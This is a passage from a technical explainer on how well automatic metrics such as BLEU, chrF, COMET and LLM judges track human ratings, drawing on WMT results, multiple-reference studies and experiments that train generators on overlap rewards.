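But pairwise accuracy treats a near-tie like a clear win. WMT's current measure, soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), compares degrees of certainty instead. For each pair of systems it takes a p-value from the human scores, $p^{h}$, and another from the metric scores, $p^{m}$. Both come from the same one-sided test of whether the first system is better. The pair then earns

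$$1 - \left|p^{h} - p^{m}\right|$$

and SPA is the average over all pairs. If the human p-value is 0.45 and the metric's is 0.55, both sets of scores show almost no difference between the systems. Pairwise accuracy counts this as an error because the two slightly favor opposite systems, while SPA gives it 0.90. A metric with no information scores about 0.5 on either measure.

### Comparing answers to the same input

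At the segment level, researchers test the metric on individual outputs. A segment was a single sentence in WMT's data until 2024 and has been a longer passage since. The result depends heavily on which outputs they compare with which. Take two answers to an easy prompt and two to a hard one:

| Prompt | Answer | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 95 | 0.60 |
| Easy | B | 90 | 0.65 |
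| Hard | C | 40 | 0.20 |
| Hard | D | 30 | 0.25 |

Over all four answers, the correlation between the human and metric scores is 0.97. But the metric scores B above A and D above C, which is the wrong order on both prompts. The correlation is high only because the metric separates the easy prompt from the hard one. WMT therefore groups by item, comparing only translations of the same source segment.

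Ties cause another difficulty. Raters often give two translations the same score, especially when both are perfect or both are useless, while a metric with many decimal places almost never does. WMT's segment-level measure counts a pair as correct if the human and metric scores agree on the order or if both are tied:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} + \text{pairs tied in both}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

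Researchers use tie calibration so that a fine-grained metric can produce ties. They treat any difference in the metric's scores below a threshold as a tie, and choose the threshold that gives the metric its highest accuracy. Suppose three translations have human scores of 90, 90 and 60 and metric scores of 0.81, 0.80 and 0.70. Without calibration, the metric gets two of the three pairs right. With a threshold of 0.02, it gets all three right.

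### Why training depends on the segment level

A metric can compare systems reliably even if it is barely better than chance at comparing individual answers. Suppose one system gives the better answer on all 1,000 prompts of a test, and a metric picks that answer with an independent probability of 55% on each prompt. The number of correct picks has a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.55 \times 0.45}$, or about 15.7. A majority requires 501 correct picks, which is more than three standard deviations below the mean, so a majority count identifies the better system about 99.9% of the time.

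Training uses individual comparisons between answers. In GRPO, only the differences in score between answers to the same prompt matter. In the table above, the metric would give the worse answers, B and D, positive advantages and make both more likely. If a developer used the 55% metric to label pairs for DPO, 45 of every 100 labels would be backwards.

Training also averages over many pairs, so the model could still improve slowly with enough prompts if the errors are independent. Out of 100 pairs, 55 would push the model the right way and 45 the wrong way, a net of 10 compared with 100 for perfect labels. But if a metric favors longer answers or penalizes paraphrases, it makes the same error on many prompts, and more data reinforces that error instead of averaging it out.

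Gao and colleagues make a similar point about evaluation. Averaging a metric's scores over more inputs reduces the random variation in a comparison of two systems but leaves any bias in place. Their remedy is to correct the metric with a small number of human ratings. Write $\Delta Y_j$ and $\Delta F_j$ for the human and metric score differences between the two systems on input $j$. With $L$ rated inputs and $U$ unrated ones, the estimated difference in quality is

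$$\hat{\delta} = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unrated}} \Delta F_j + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{rated}} \big(\Delta Y_j - \lambda\, \Delta F_j\big)$$

The first term uses the metric scores, and the second subtracts their bias, as measured on the rated inputs. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, however poor the metric. If there are far more unrated inputs than rated ones and $\lambda$ is well chosen, the metric reduces the number of human ratings needed by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between $\Delta Y$ and $\Delta F$. A correlation of 0.5 would save about a quarter of the ratings.

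Because the correlation is squared, a correlation of −0.5 would save just as much as one of 0.5. When evaluating systems, a developer can correct for a metric that ranks answers backwards, but using the same metric as a reward would make the model worse.

### Early evidence against overlap metrics

Researchers began to doubt BLEU soon after it was introduced. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn argued in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006) that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. In a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English systems, the system that human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU score.

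They also pointed out that BLEU gives many different sentences the same score. The earlier candidate "the cat is on the mat" splits into three pieces at the points where two neighboring words don't match the reference: "the cat", "is" and "on the mat". Rearranging these pieces doesn't break any matching sequence, so all six orders, including "is on the mat the cat", get the same BLEU score. Longer sentences with more breaks allow thousands of such orders.

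Reference-based scores matched human judgment less closely outside translation. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) compared several metrics with human ratings of chatbot replies. The metrics correlated very weakly with the ratings on Twitter conversations, and not at all on technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. Dialogue is hard to score against a reference because a question such as "do you want to see a film tonight?" has many good answers that share no words and may mean opposite things.

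In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018), Reiter collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human judgments from 34 papers. He concluded that the evidence supports using BLEU for its original purpose, checking the progress of translation systems during development, but not for judging individual texts or for use outside translation. Training on BLEU uses it to judge individual texts, and training a chatbot on BLEU also uses it outside translation. However, Chang and colleagues found that BLEU agreed surprisingly well with human preferences on chatbot answers.

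Summarization falls between translation and dialogue, because a good summary has to cover certain content but can be worded in many ways. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2021) compared 14 metrics with expert ratings of news summaries for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Most metrics matched the expert ratings least well on coherence. That makes sense for a score based on matching words or phrases, since it depends little on whether one sentence follows from another. Agreement also depends on which model wrote the summaries. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE's agreement with human judgment fell as the summarizer improved.

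By 2022 the case against using overlap metrics to evaluate translation looked settled. The report on that year's WMT metrics task, by Freitag, Rei and colleagues, had "Stop Using BLEU" in its subtitle. Learned metrics agreed better with human ratings than the overlap metrics BLEU and chrF did, and they remained reliable across different kinds of text. They still performed better in 2023 and 2024, even when large language models produced the translations.

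### The surprise of WMT25

The 2025 results did not follow the earlier pattern. WMT25 covered 16 language pairs, and professional translators wrote references from scratch for 14 of them. The texts came from news, short stories, social media and video transcripts, and the organizers chose hard ones using an automatic difficulty estimate. Each language pair had translations from about 20 systems. Raters used ESA for 14 pairs and MQM for two.

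Lavie and colleagues tested 48 metrics and judges on these ratings. Twelve were LLM judges, general-purpose models that received the same simple prompt and no reference. The selected averages below cover the 14 pairs with references and use SPA at the system level and tie-calibrated accuracy at the segment level.

| Scorer | Method | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
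| TASER-Ref | Reasoning model (o3) as judge, with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Embedding similarity | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Character overlap | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | Embedding similarity | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | Word overlap | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | Learned metric, with reference | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET-22 | Learned metric, with reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
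| COMETKiwi-22 | Quality estimation | 0.526 | 0.484 |

Large LLM judges led at the system level. At the segment level, the top three groups of statistically similar scorers contained only YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore. (YiSi-1 works much like BERTScore and gives rare words more weight.) Even BLEU finished above the learned metrics at both levels.

The segment-level differences are small, however. YiSi-1 gets only about 56% of pairs right, less than two percentage points more than COMET-22. Sentinel-src, another entry in the test, uses only the source text, so it gives all translations of a segment the same score and is right only when the human scores are tied. Its accuracy was 0.193, which implies that about 19% of pairs were human ties. A scorer that picked a winner at random for every pair would get half of the other 81% right, or about 40%. The best metrics are about 16 points above that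 chance level.

By that standard, Claude 4's 35% is worse than guessing, which is surprising given its strong system-level result. The likely reason is that an LLM judge tends to give round scores such as 85, so it ties many translations that raters distinguish. Tie calibration can't separate equal scores, although it can merge close ones. A developer who used such a judge as a reward in GRPO would have the same problem, because answers with equal scores get equal advantages.

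Ties don't explain why overlap metrics beat learned ones, which also produce fine-grained scores. When Lavie and colleagues replaced SPA with ordinary pairwise accuracy, the ranking barely changed, so the choice of system-level measure wasn't responsible either.

Removing certain translation systems made much more difference. Some developers had tuned their systems to score well on COMET or similar metrics, which can lead those metrics to overrate the translations. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems that were unlikely to have been tuned this way, mostly general-purpose LLMs and public translation services, COMET-22's system-level score rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's barely changed, from 0.789 to 0.786. chrF's lead shrank from 0.080 to 0.016, so optimization against learned metrics may account for most of its lead at the system level. They didn't repeat this test at the segment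 level.

They suggest several other causes without testing them separately. The texts were harder and longer than before, so each language pair had fewer segments, and the translations varied more in quality because the test covered more languages. The selection of texts for rating may also have helped chrF. To avoid paying people to rate near-identical translations, the organizers used chrF to find the texts that systems had translated most differently and sent only the top half to raters, so the rated translations were ones that chrF could clearly tell apart.

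Overlap metrics also depended heavily on good references. Raters ranked the reference above every system in five language pairs, but around the middle in English to Russian, English to Chinese and Czech to German. From the first group to the second, chrF's system-level score fell by 0.152 and BLEU's by 0.151, compared with 0.043 for COMET-22 and 0.030 for GPT-4.1.

A difference in scores has to be fairly large before human raters are likely to agree with it. For a pair of systems in WMT25, a BLEU difference of 3.0 points gave 80% confidence that raters would also find a significant difference in the same direction. The BLEU difference became statistically reliable at 0.87 points. A developer could therefore measure a reliable improvement in BLEU that people wouldn't notice.

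### Failures that averages hide

Average agreement is weak evidence of how well a metric catches rare, serious errors, which matter most for safety. Lavie and colleagues also tested whether a low score could identify catastrophic translations, those a rater had scored below 10 out of 100. Many were in the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Serbian in Latin letters when the task called for Cyrillic. They measured success with F1, which combines the share of catastrophes found with the share of flagged translations that were catastrophic. For English to Serbian, a second human rater reached 86%, GPT-4.1 74%, COMET-22 42% and chrF 17%. For English to Egyptian Arabic, chrF reached 80%, but even sentinel-src, which doesn't use the translation, reached 76% because catastrophes were so common.

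Outside teams contributed four challenge sets, collections of examples that target a suspected weakness:

- CoDrift contains translations that begin faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. Quality-estimation models such as COMETKiwi and MetricX often gave them high scores.
- GAMBIT+ pairs translations that differ only in the gender of a worker whose gender the source leaves open. Every scorer in the analysis treated the two versions differently. The average gap was below 4% for some learned metrics and above 100% for one system.
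- MSLC25 tests odd cases, such as empty strings and text in the wrong language, and some scorers gave unexpected results.
- SSA-MTE covers 11 language pairs involving African languages. Most correlations with human ratings were below 0.4, and for Portuguese to Emakhuwa they fell to about 0.1. chrF did about as well there as MetricX-25, the strongest learned metric that teams had submitted.

The last result fits the main finding. Learned metrics have an advantage when the test resembles their training data, but they have had little or no such data for many African languages. chrF involves no training, so this lack of data doesn't affect it.

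### How good are the human ratings?

Part of the disagreement between metrics and raters may come from the raters. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, asked professional linguists to annotate pairs of English-to-Russian translations from WMT24 and WMT25. They then measured how often other raters and automatic scorers picked the same translation as the experts:

| Rater or scorer | Agreement with experts |
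|---|---|
| Another expert | 75.3% |
| Best combination of LLMs | 69.3% |
| Bilingual raters without translation training, translations side by side | 68.0% |
| Bilingual raters without translation training, one translation at a time | 65.0% |
| xCOMET-XXL, a learned metric | 58.3% |
| WMT's own annotators | 42.7% |

WMT's annotators marked only 12.3% of the errors that the experts marked, so they probably gave many pairs of translations equal scores. A metric that correctly preferred one translation in such a pair would lose credit for it. This is only one language pair, and English to Russian also had a weak reference, but it gives some reason to doubt the low segment-level scores in WMT25.

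Other evidence supports the human ratings. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that, on WMT25's data, two people agreed with each other on the location of errors significantly better than LLMs agreed with people. Two raters would not agree that well if the ratings were mostly noise.

### What changed in WMT26

The next test, WMT26 (2026), changed both the ratings and the references. It covered 21 language pairs and prioritized eight. Raters saw three translations at once, which should make their scores for the same text easier to compare. The references were machine translations that people had corrected, or that the organizers had selected and checked automatically, instead of translations that translators wrote from scratch.

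This time LLM judges led at both levels. *Hy-MT3* reproduces official results for the eight priority pairs:

| Scorer | System level (SPA) | Segment level (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, LLM judge | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, LLM judge | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU, BLEU on word pieces | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| BERTScore | 0.858 | 0.496 |
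| xCOMET-XXL | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 0.724 | 0.426 |

Both of these LLM judges worked without a reference and beat chrF by more than 0.13 at the segment level, but by only about 0.03 at the system level. Another LLM judge, gemba-poly, which runs on the older Llama 3.3 70B, scored 0.510 at the segment level, below chrF. COMET-22 scored slightly above chrF at the segment level but below it at the system level.

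Better models may explain the reversal, but WMT26 also changed the segment-level measure. The new one, Pairwise Difference Pearson, correlates human and metric score differences between translations of the same segment, so it takes the size of each difference into account. Suppose raters give three translations 90, 88 and 50, and an LLM judge gives them 85, 85 and 60. Under the WMT25 measure, the judge's tie makes one of the three pairs wrong. Under the new one, a difference of 0 is close to a difference of 2, and the correlation is almost perfect. The new measure therefore penalizes judges less for giving round scores. It also suits GRPO better than DPO, which ignores the size of score differences. The segment-level figures for 2025 and 2026 are not comparable, so they can't show how much the judges improved.

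### Metrics outside their home domain

WMT's texts resemble the data that developers use to build and tune most translation metrics, so its results may overstate how closely those metrics follow human judgment. In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested metrics on news, which their training data covered, and on two technical domains that it did not. They used the same six translation systems throughout and the same annotators within each of three language pairs, whereas earlier studies had often changed the systems or the annotators along with the domain. The annotators produced 18,800 error annotations.

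Most of the metrics' apparent robustness in new domains, where segment-level agreement reached up to 0.69, disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences between annotators. Averaging several people's annotations raised human agreement by up to 0.11, which showed how much better a scorer could have done. In the unfamiliar domain of chemistry, the metrics reached an agreement of 0.78 to 0.83, compared with 0.96 for the human annotators.

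Schmidt and colleagues therefore recommend comparing how well a metric agrees with people to how well people agree with each other in the same domain. An agreement of 0.8 is excellent if two experts also reach 0.8, but falls well short if they reach 0.96. The requests that developers most want a model to handle safely, such as questions about drug interactions, are often technical ones on which experts agree and a metric has had little training.

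## How far do more and better references help?

The safe paraphrase "combining them is dangerous so avoid it" scored 0 because it shared no words with the only reference. The obvious fix is to add it as a second reference, which would raise its score to 1. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) scored translations against several human references so that legitimate differences in word choice and word order would be penalized less. One human translator scored 0.257 against two references and 0.347 against four. Extra references therefore raise a text's score even when the text stays the same. They help training only if they raise the scores of good answers more than those of bad ones.

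### How many valid answers a sentence has

*A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (Bawden, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the reference "This did not bother anybody" and an equally good translation, "Nobody was bothered by this", which shares only the word "this" with it. Because such alternatives multiply, a sentence of ten phrases, each with ten interchangeable wordings, has ten billion versions.

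In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) tried to write down every correct translation of a sentence. Their annotators typed equivalents for short phrases, such as "prime minister", "premier" and "head of government", then combined these into longer phrases until they had covered the sentence. The test used 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, which averaged 24 words. An annotator needed two to two and a half hours per sentence. Once the work of all annotators was merged, the median Arabic sentence had 21 billion English translations and the median Chinese sentence had 26 billion.

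Even so, the collection often lacked translations that other people had written independently. Turning one of them into its closest match in the collection took edits amounting to 19% of the sentence's length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of the edits were trivial, such as an optional "the" or a different spelling.

Dreyer and Marcu then scored machine translations by their edit distance from the closest of these billions, and compared the distances with the number of corrections human editors needed to make. For single sentences translated from Chinese, the correlation was 0.71, against 0.46 for BLEU with one reference and 0.61 with four. For Arabic, it was 0.64, against 0.51 for BLEU with one reference and 0.68 with four. Four ordinary references thus did slightly better on Arabic than billions of constructed ones, so coverage can't be the only problem.

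### What a score rewards when references vary

Suppose that the writers who might answer a prompt $x$ would produce the reference $y'$ with probability $P(y' \mid x)$. The expected similarity of an answer $y$ is then

$$U(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim P}\big[s(y, y')\big] = \sum_{y'} P(y' \mid x)\, s(y, y')$$

where $s$ is any reference-matching metric. *Hyperparameter-Free Approach for Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) defines the best translation as the candidate that maximizes this quantity over the distribution of human references. That distribution is unknown, so minimum Bayes risk decoding, the method in the title, uses the model's own samples in its place and picks the candidate most similar to them on average. Scoring every sample against every other is expensive. As *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) notes, the cost grows with the square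 of the number of samples.

The formula also matters to a developer who has only one reference per prompt. The model can't determine which valid answer the writer chose, so over many similar prompts, the answer with the highest expected similarity to the reference earns the highest average reward.

The highest-scoring answer depends on the metric. If $s$ is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, $U(y)$ is the probability of $y$, so the highest-scoring answer is the single most common one, as *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) points out. Metrics that give partial credit favor an answer close to all the other likely ones. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) quotes an older description of the result as a "consensus" translation.

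If the references "do not drive tonight", "do not drive alone" and "do not drive far" are equally likely, each averages 0.83 under ROUGE-1 F1, because it scores 1 against itself and 0.75 against each of the other two. The answer "do not drive" scores 6/7, or 0.86, against all three. It scores higher than any of the references, although nobody wrote it, because it leaves out the one word that makes each reference specific.

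Consensus is often useful in translation, since an odd error in one sample is unlikely to recur in the others. But it removes useful details that only a minority of writers include. In the medicine example, the short reference and the longer one that adds "because they can cause bleeding" have an $F_1$ of 0.74 against each other. If 20% of writers give the reason, the short answer has an expected score of $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.74$, or about 0.95, and the longer one about 0.79. The longer answer scores higher only if more than half of the writers give the reason.

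A developer who has several references for the same prompt can avoid this pull toward the middle by scoring a response against each one and keeping only the highest score, as Lin does for ROUGE. Each of the three driving references then scores 1, and "do not drive" stays at 0.86. BLEU instead pools the references, so it can reward a response for combining phrases from different references, whether or not the combination is valid.

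### Better references

References also have their own style. Human translators tend to keep the word order and sentence structure of the source, which produces "translationese", text that is accurate but less natural than what a native speaker would write. If the references have this style, an overlap metric gives higher scores to systems that share it.

In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) tested whether different references would remove the bias. They used the 22 English-to-German systems of WMT 2019 and a test set of 1,997 sentences. Professional linguists wrote a second translation of every sentence, and others were told to paraphrase both sets of references as much as possible without changing the meaning. The team then compared the BLEU ranking of the systems with the human ranking using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of systems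 that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

τ was 0.72 with the standard reference and 0.79 with its paraphrase. If there were no ties, the share of correctly ordered pairs rose from 86% to about 90%. Raters had judged the paraphrases slightly less accurate than the originals (81.8 against 85.3 out of 100), so the reference that people rate highest isn't necessarily the one that makes a metric most reliable.

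Three other systems showed the bias more directly. One was trained only on translated sentence pairs. The other two also used ordinary German text, one through a program that edits translations to sound more natural and the other through back-translation, which creates extra training pairs by translating German text into English.

| System | Human rating | BLEU, standard reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
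|---|---|---|---|
| Translated pairs only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With automatic post-editing | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

With the standard reference, BLEU ranked the worst system first. With the paraphrased reference, it ranked the systems in the same order as humans did, but only 0.2 points separated each system from the next, so the result for the 22 systems is stronger evidence. The matching phrases suggest a reason for the improvement. For the winning WMT system, the four-token sequence that most often matched the standard reference was the German for ", he said.", with 28 matches. The most frequent matches with the paraphrases were sequences such as "Wheeling, West Virginia", which are more specific to the content of the text.

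These are system-level results. Sentence-level results matter more for training, and Zouhar and Bojar (2024) studied them in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*. They used four Czech translations of the same English news, by translators ranging from ordinary vendors to translation scholars. Averaged over six metrics, the worst translation gave a τ of 0.129, a good professional one 0.154, and the scholars' version, the most expensive, only 0.147. The scholars had often restructured sentences to make the Czech more natural, so the machine translations, which followed the English more closely, matched their version less well.

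So the same kind of rewriting that improved the ranking of systems in German seems to have made single Czech sentences harder to score. Both findings can be right, because restructured references remove a bias toward one style, which matters when comparing whole systems, but also leave fewer matching words in each sentence, which makes individual scores noisier.

Zouhar and Bojar also found that lightly correcting an existing reference usually improved it, and that using all four translations raised τ to about 0.166. Adding references helped up to about seven. Agreement with human ratings was still low. A τ of 0.166 means the metrics ordered about 58% of pairs correctly, even though the test included only pairs whose human ratings differed by more than 25 points out of 100.

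### More references

Human references are expensive, so several teams have generated extra ones automatically. Bawden and colleagues trained paraphrasing models and added up to 20 paraphrases per reference for translation into English. With five paraphrases per reference, the best method that didn't use the systems' output raised BLEU's average correlation with human ratings by 0.024 at the system level and 0.017 at the segment level. Replacing BLEU with the best metrics of that year would have raised the correlation by 0.079 and 0.117. Ten or 20 paraphrases did no better than five.

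They found the reason by checking individual comparisons. Extra references corrected up to 9.6% of the choices between two translations, but reversed almost as many choices that had been right. Even human-written paraphrases corrected 8.3% and made 6.5% wrong, a net gain of less than two percentage points. Each new reference adds word sequences that a bad translation may also contain.

Large language models write better paraphrases. Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, asked a version of GPT-3.5 to rewrite each reference in ten ways, for example with synonyms, a different word order or more formal language. They kept the best match among the original and the ten rewrites. On WMT22 data, this changed the share of system pairs in the right order across three language pairs, and the segment-level τ for Chinese to English, as follows:

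| Metric | System accuracy, 1 reference | System accuracy, 11 references | Segment τ, 1 reference | Segment τ, 11 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 71.5% | 77.7% | 0.145 | 0.194 |
| chrF | 75.9% | 78.5% | 0.147 | 0.191 |
| BERTScore | 77.4% | 82.1% | 0.316 | 0.342 |
| COMET | 82.8% | 83.9% | 0.356 | 0.368 |

Overlap metrics gained the most, as expected, because they can't match a paraphrase to a reference that is worded differently. But BLEU with 11 references still did worse than COMET with one, and its segment-level τ was little more than half as high. The gains also flattened out, and Tang and colleagues suggest that using more than 20 references is rarely worthwhile.

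How the scores were combined mattered as much as the references. Compared with using a single reference, keeping the best match raised the Chinese-to-English τ by 0.029, averaged over the metrics, whereas taking the mean lowered it by 0.011. A good translation resembles some rewrites and not others, so taking the mean penalizes it for every wording it didn't use. Zouhar and Bojar saw no such difference, perhaps because they averaged over careful human translations instead of deliberately varied rewrites.

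For BLEU, pooling references did about as well as the best match. Freitag and colleagues had found no benefit from pooling. With all four of their references, BLEU's τ was 0.75, compared with 0.79 for one paraphrased reference alone. The paraphrases mostly matched word sequences that the standard references already covered, so adding them barely changed the scores, and the bias toward translationese remained.

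Extra references have helped most in dialogue, where a single reference worked worst. If a caller tells an emergency operator about a break-in, the operator could ask when it happened, ask whether anyone is hurt, or promise to send someone. In *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019) collected four additional human replies for each of 6,740 points in everyday conversations. They then took 100 conversations, each with one reply from a person and four from different models, and compared metrics with human ratings of those 500 replies.

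BLEU's rank correlation with the ratings rose from 0.03, effectively zero, with the original reference to 0.22 with all five references and best-match scoring. ROUGE-L's correlation rose from 0.07 to the same level. On the full test set, BLEU (up to bigrams) scored human replies below those of three of the four models when it used the original references, but clearly above all four when it used five references. The benefit leveled off at about eight references. A correlation of 0.22 is still weak, and the extra references also raised the scores of dull replies.

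Recent work supports this for tasks with a narrow range of valid answers. *LLM-Based Multi-Reference Evaluation for Efficient and Robust Assessment of Phrase Break Annotations* (2026) studies where a speaker can pause in a sentence. With a single reference, the automatic score rejected many annotations that people accepted. Using multiple references shrank the average gap between automatic and human acceptance rates to about 7%. Chang and colleagues also report that BLEU agrees better with human preferences on chatbot answers as they add synthetic references. For LLM judges that see references, *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* found that going from one reference to five raised accuracy only from 81.4% to 82.3%.

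The benefit may disappear once models write as well as the people who supply the references. In *References Matter* (2025), every added reference brought the metrics closer to human ratings for 16 systems that predate large language models. For four large language models, tested on 48 documents of 12 kinds, going from one reference to five either made no difference or slightly reduced the metrics' agreement with the ratings. That agreement was close to zero throughout. Raters generally scored these models' summaries above the human references. They picked Claude 3.5's summary as the best for a document 17% of the time and a given human summary 9% of the time. Four models are limited evidence, but the result fits the ceiling described earlier, since more references of the same quality give an answer more ways to match but no credit for being better than all of them.

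*References Matter* also scored each human summary against the others for the same document. On the news set with 11 references, ROUGE-L averaged about 28 out of 100. ROUGE-1 with best-match scoring varied by about 35 points between human summaries of a typical article, more than between the systems tested. A reward based on one of those summaries would depend heavily on who wrote it.

### When references disagree about what to say

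In translation and summarization, the source text largely determines the content of a good answer, so references differ mainly in wording. When someone asks for advice or permission, references can disagree about the answer itself. For example, if an employee asks an assistant whether they may share a file, one writer might supply the reference "yes you may share the file" and another "no you may not share the file".

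Now consider the answer "yes you may not share the file". All seven of its words occur in one reference or the other, and so do its six bigrams and five trigrams. Of its four 4-grams, only "yes you may not" is missing. The closest reference also has seven words, so there is no brevity penalty, and the score is

$$\text{BLEU} = \big(1 \cdot 1 \cdot 1 \cdot \tfrac{3}{4}\big)^{1/4} \approx 0.93$$

The developer could instead score the answer against each reference separately and keep the higher score. Against the "no" reference, the answer's n-gram precisions are 6/7, 5/6, 4/5 and 3/4, which gives a BLEU score of 0.81. Against the "yes" reference, no 4-gram matches, so unsmoothed BLEU is 0. This method therefore lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.81, which is still very high for a contradiction.

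| Answer | BLEU, pooled | BLEU, best match | ROUGE-1 F1, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes you may share the file | 1 | 1 | 0.885 |
| no you may not share the file | 1 | 1 | 0.885 |
| yes you may not share the file | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.890 |
| ask the owner before you send it | 0 | 0 | 0.297 |

The last column shows the expected similarity if both references are equally likely. The contradictory answer scores higher on this measure than both coherent ones, because its "yes" matches one reference and its "not" matches the other. In a GRPO group of these four answers, it would get the largest advantage. The suggestion to ask the owner, which may be the most helpful answer, scores lowest under every rule.

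Best-match scoring at least ranks the contradiction below the two references, but it gives "yes" and "no" the same score of 1. The scores therefore contain no information about whether the employee may share the file, and training would reinforce whichever answer the model already tends to give.

Collecting more references doesn't ensure that the right answer scores highest, because the mean score favors the majority's answer. If seven out of ten writers say yes, the mean ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.93 for the "yes" reference and 0.84 for the "no" reference. Asking a thousand writers would only give a more precise estimate of the 70%. The majority could still be wrong, because the other 30% might have noticed that the file contains customers' medical records.

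The best fix depends on why the writers disagree. If they imagined different files, a fuller prompt would remove the conflict, or a single reference could state the condition, such as "you may share it if the owner agrees". If they disagree even with the same facts, for instance about how to weigh a colleague's convenience against a customer's privacy, the developer has to choose a policy before anyone writes a reference.

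Preference judgments don't remove that choice. If 70% of raters prefer "yes", the Bradley-Terry model gives it an advantage of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85 points, so a reward model fitted to these judgments also favors the majority answer. But raters on both sides can see that "yes you may not share the file" doesn't answer the question.

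## What happens when a model is trained to maximize overlap with a reference?

The comparisons so far used different metrics to rank a fixed set of answers. In training, the model changes its answers to raise its score, so it can start producing kinds of text that were rare when researchers tested the metric. A metric that matches human ratings on ordinary answers may therefore make a poor reward. The direct test is to train a model on the metric and ask people to rate its answers.

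### Early gains in the metric

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) trained text generators on BLEU or ROUGE, the same metrics used to test them. They built on REINFORCE, an older and simpler relative of GRPO that learns from one sampled answer at a time.

REINFORCE can't start from an untrained model. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{40}$ ten-word headlines, almost all of them nonsense that earns no reward. Ranzato and colleagues therefore began with supervised training on references. They then applied REINFORCE to only the last two or three words of each answer and extended it backwards in stages until it covered the whole answer.

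| Task | Metric | Supervised | Trained on the metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 16.22 |
| Translation of talks | BLEU | 17.74 | 20.73 |
| Image captions | BLEU | 27.8 | 29.16 |

The gains depended on the choice of metric. On headlines, the supervised model had a BLEU score of 8.16. Training on BLEU raised it to 9.32, but training on ROUGE-2 lowered it to 5.80, even though both metrics count shared word sequences. The ROUGE-2 reward measured only recall, so it didn't penalize extra words as BLEU does, which may explain the drop. The paper includes some sample outputs but no human ratings, so we can't tell whether readers would have noticed any improvement.

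### Higher BLEU without better translations

Google tried the idea in a much larger system and did collect ratings. Its engineers first trained a network on reference translations, then refined it with reinforcement learning (*Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, 2016). Because BLEU works badly on single sentences, they used a variant called GLEU as the reward. GLEU is the lower of precision and recall, computed over all sequences of one to four words pooled together.

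In the earlier cat example, the reference and the candidate "the cat is on the mat" each contain 18 such sequences. Nine of them match, so GLEU is 0.5. The short candidate "the cat sat" has perfect precision, but its six sequences cover a third of the reference's 18, so it scores 0.33. A candidate with no matching 4-grams can still score above zero, unlike in unsmoothed BLEU.

Refinement raised the average BLEU score of eight English-to-French models from 38.95 to 39.92. For English to German, BLEU fell slightly on the test set, from 24.67 to 24.60. Google then combined the eight French models and asked bilingual raters to score 500 translations from 0 to 6:

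| English-to-French system | BLEU | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | | 4.82 |

The paper offers three possible explanations for the missing human gain: the sample was small, the BLEU gain was small, and BLEU may not match what raters value. The first two are plausible. The neural system scored 3.35 points higher than the phrase-based system on BLEU and 0.59 points higher with human raters. At that rate, a gain of 0.81 BLEU points would add only about 0.14 to the human score, which might not be detectable with 500 examples. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training on overlap is useless, but Google left reinforcement learning out of its tests on production data because it doubted that the method improved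 anything besides BLEU.

### Higher ROUGE and worse summaries

In summarization, the effect was large enough to see. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. One model learned only from reference summaries. Another started from that model and continued with ROUGE-L as its only reward. A third combined the two losses:

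$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{SFT}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9984$$

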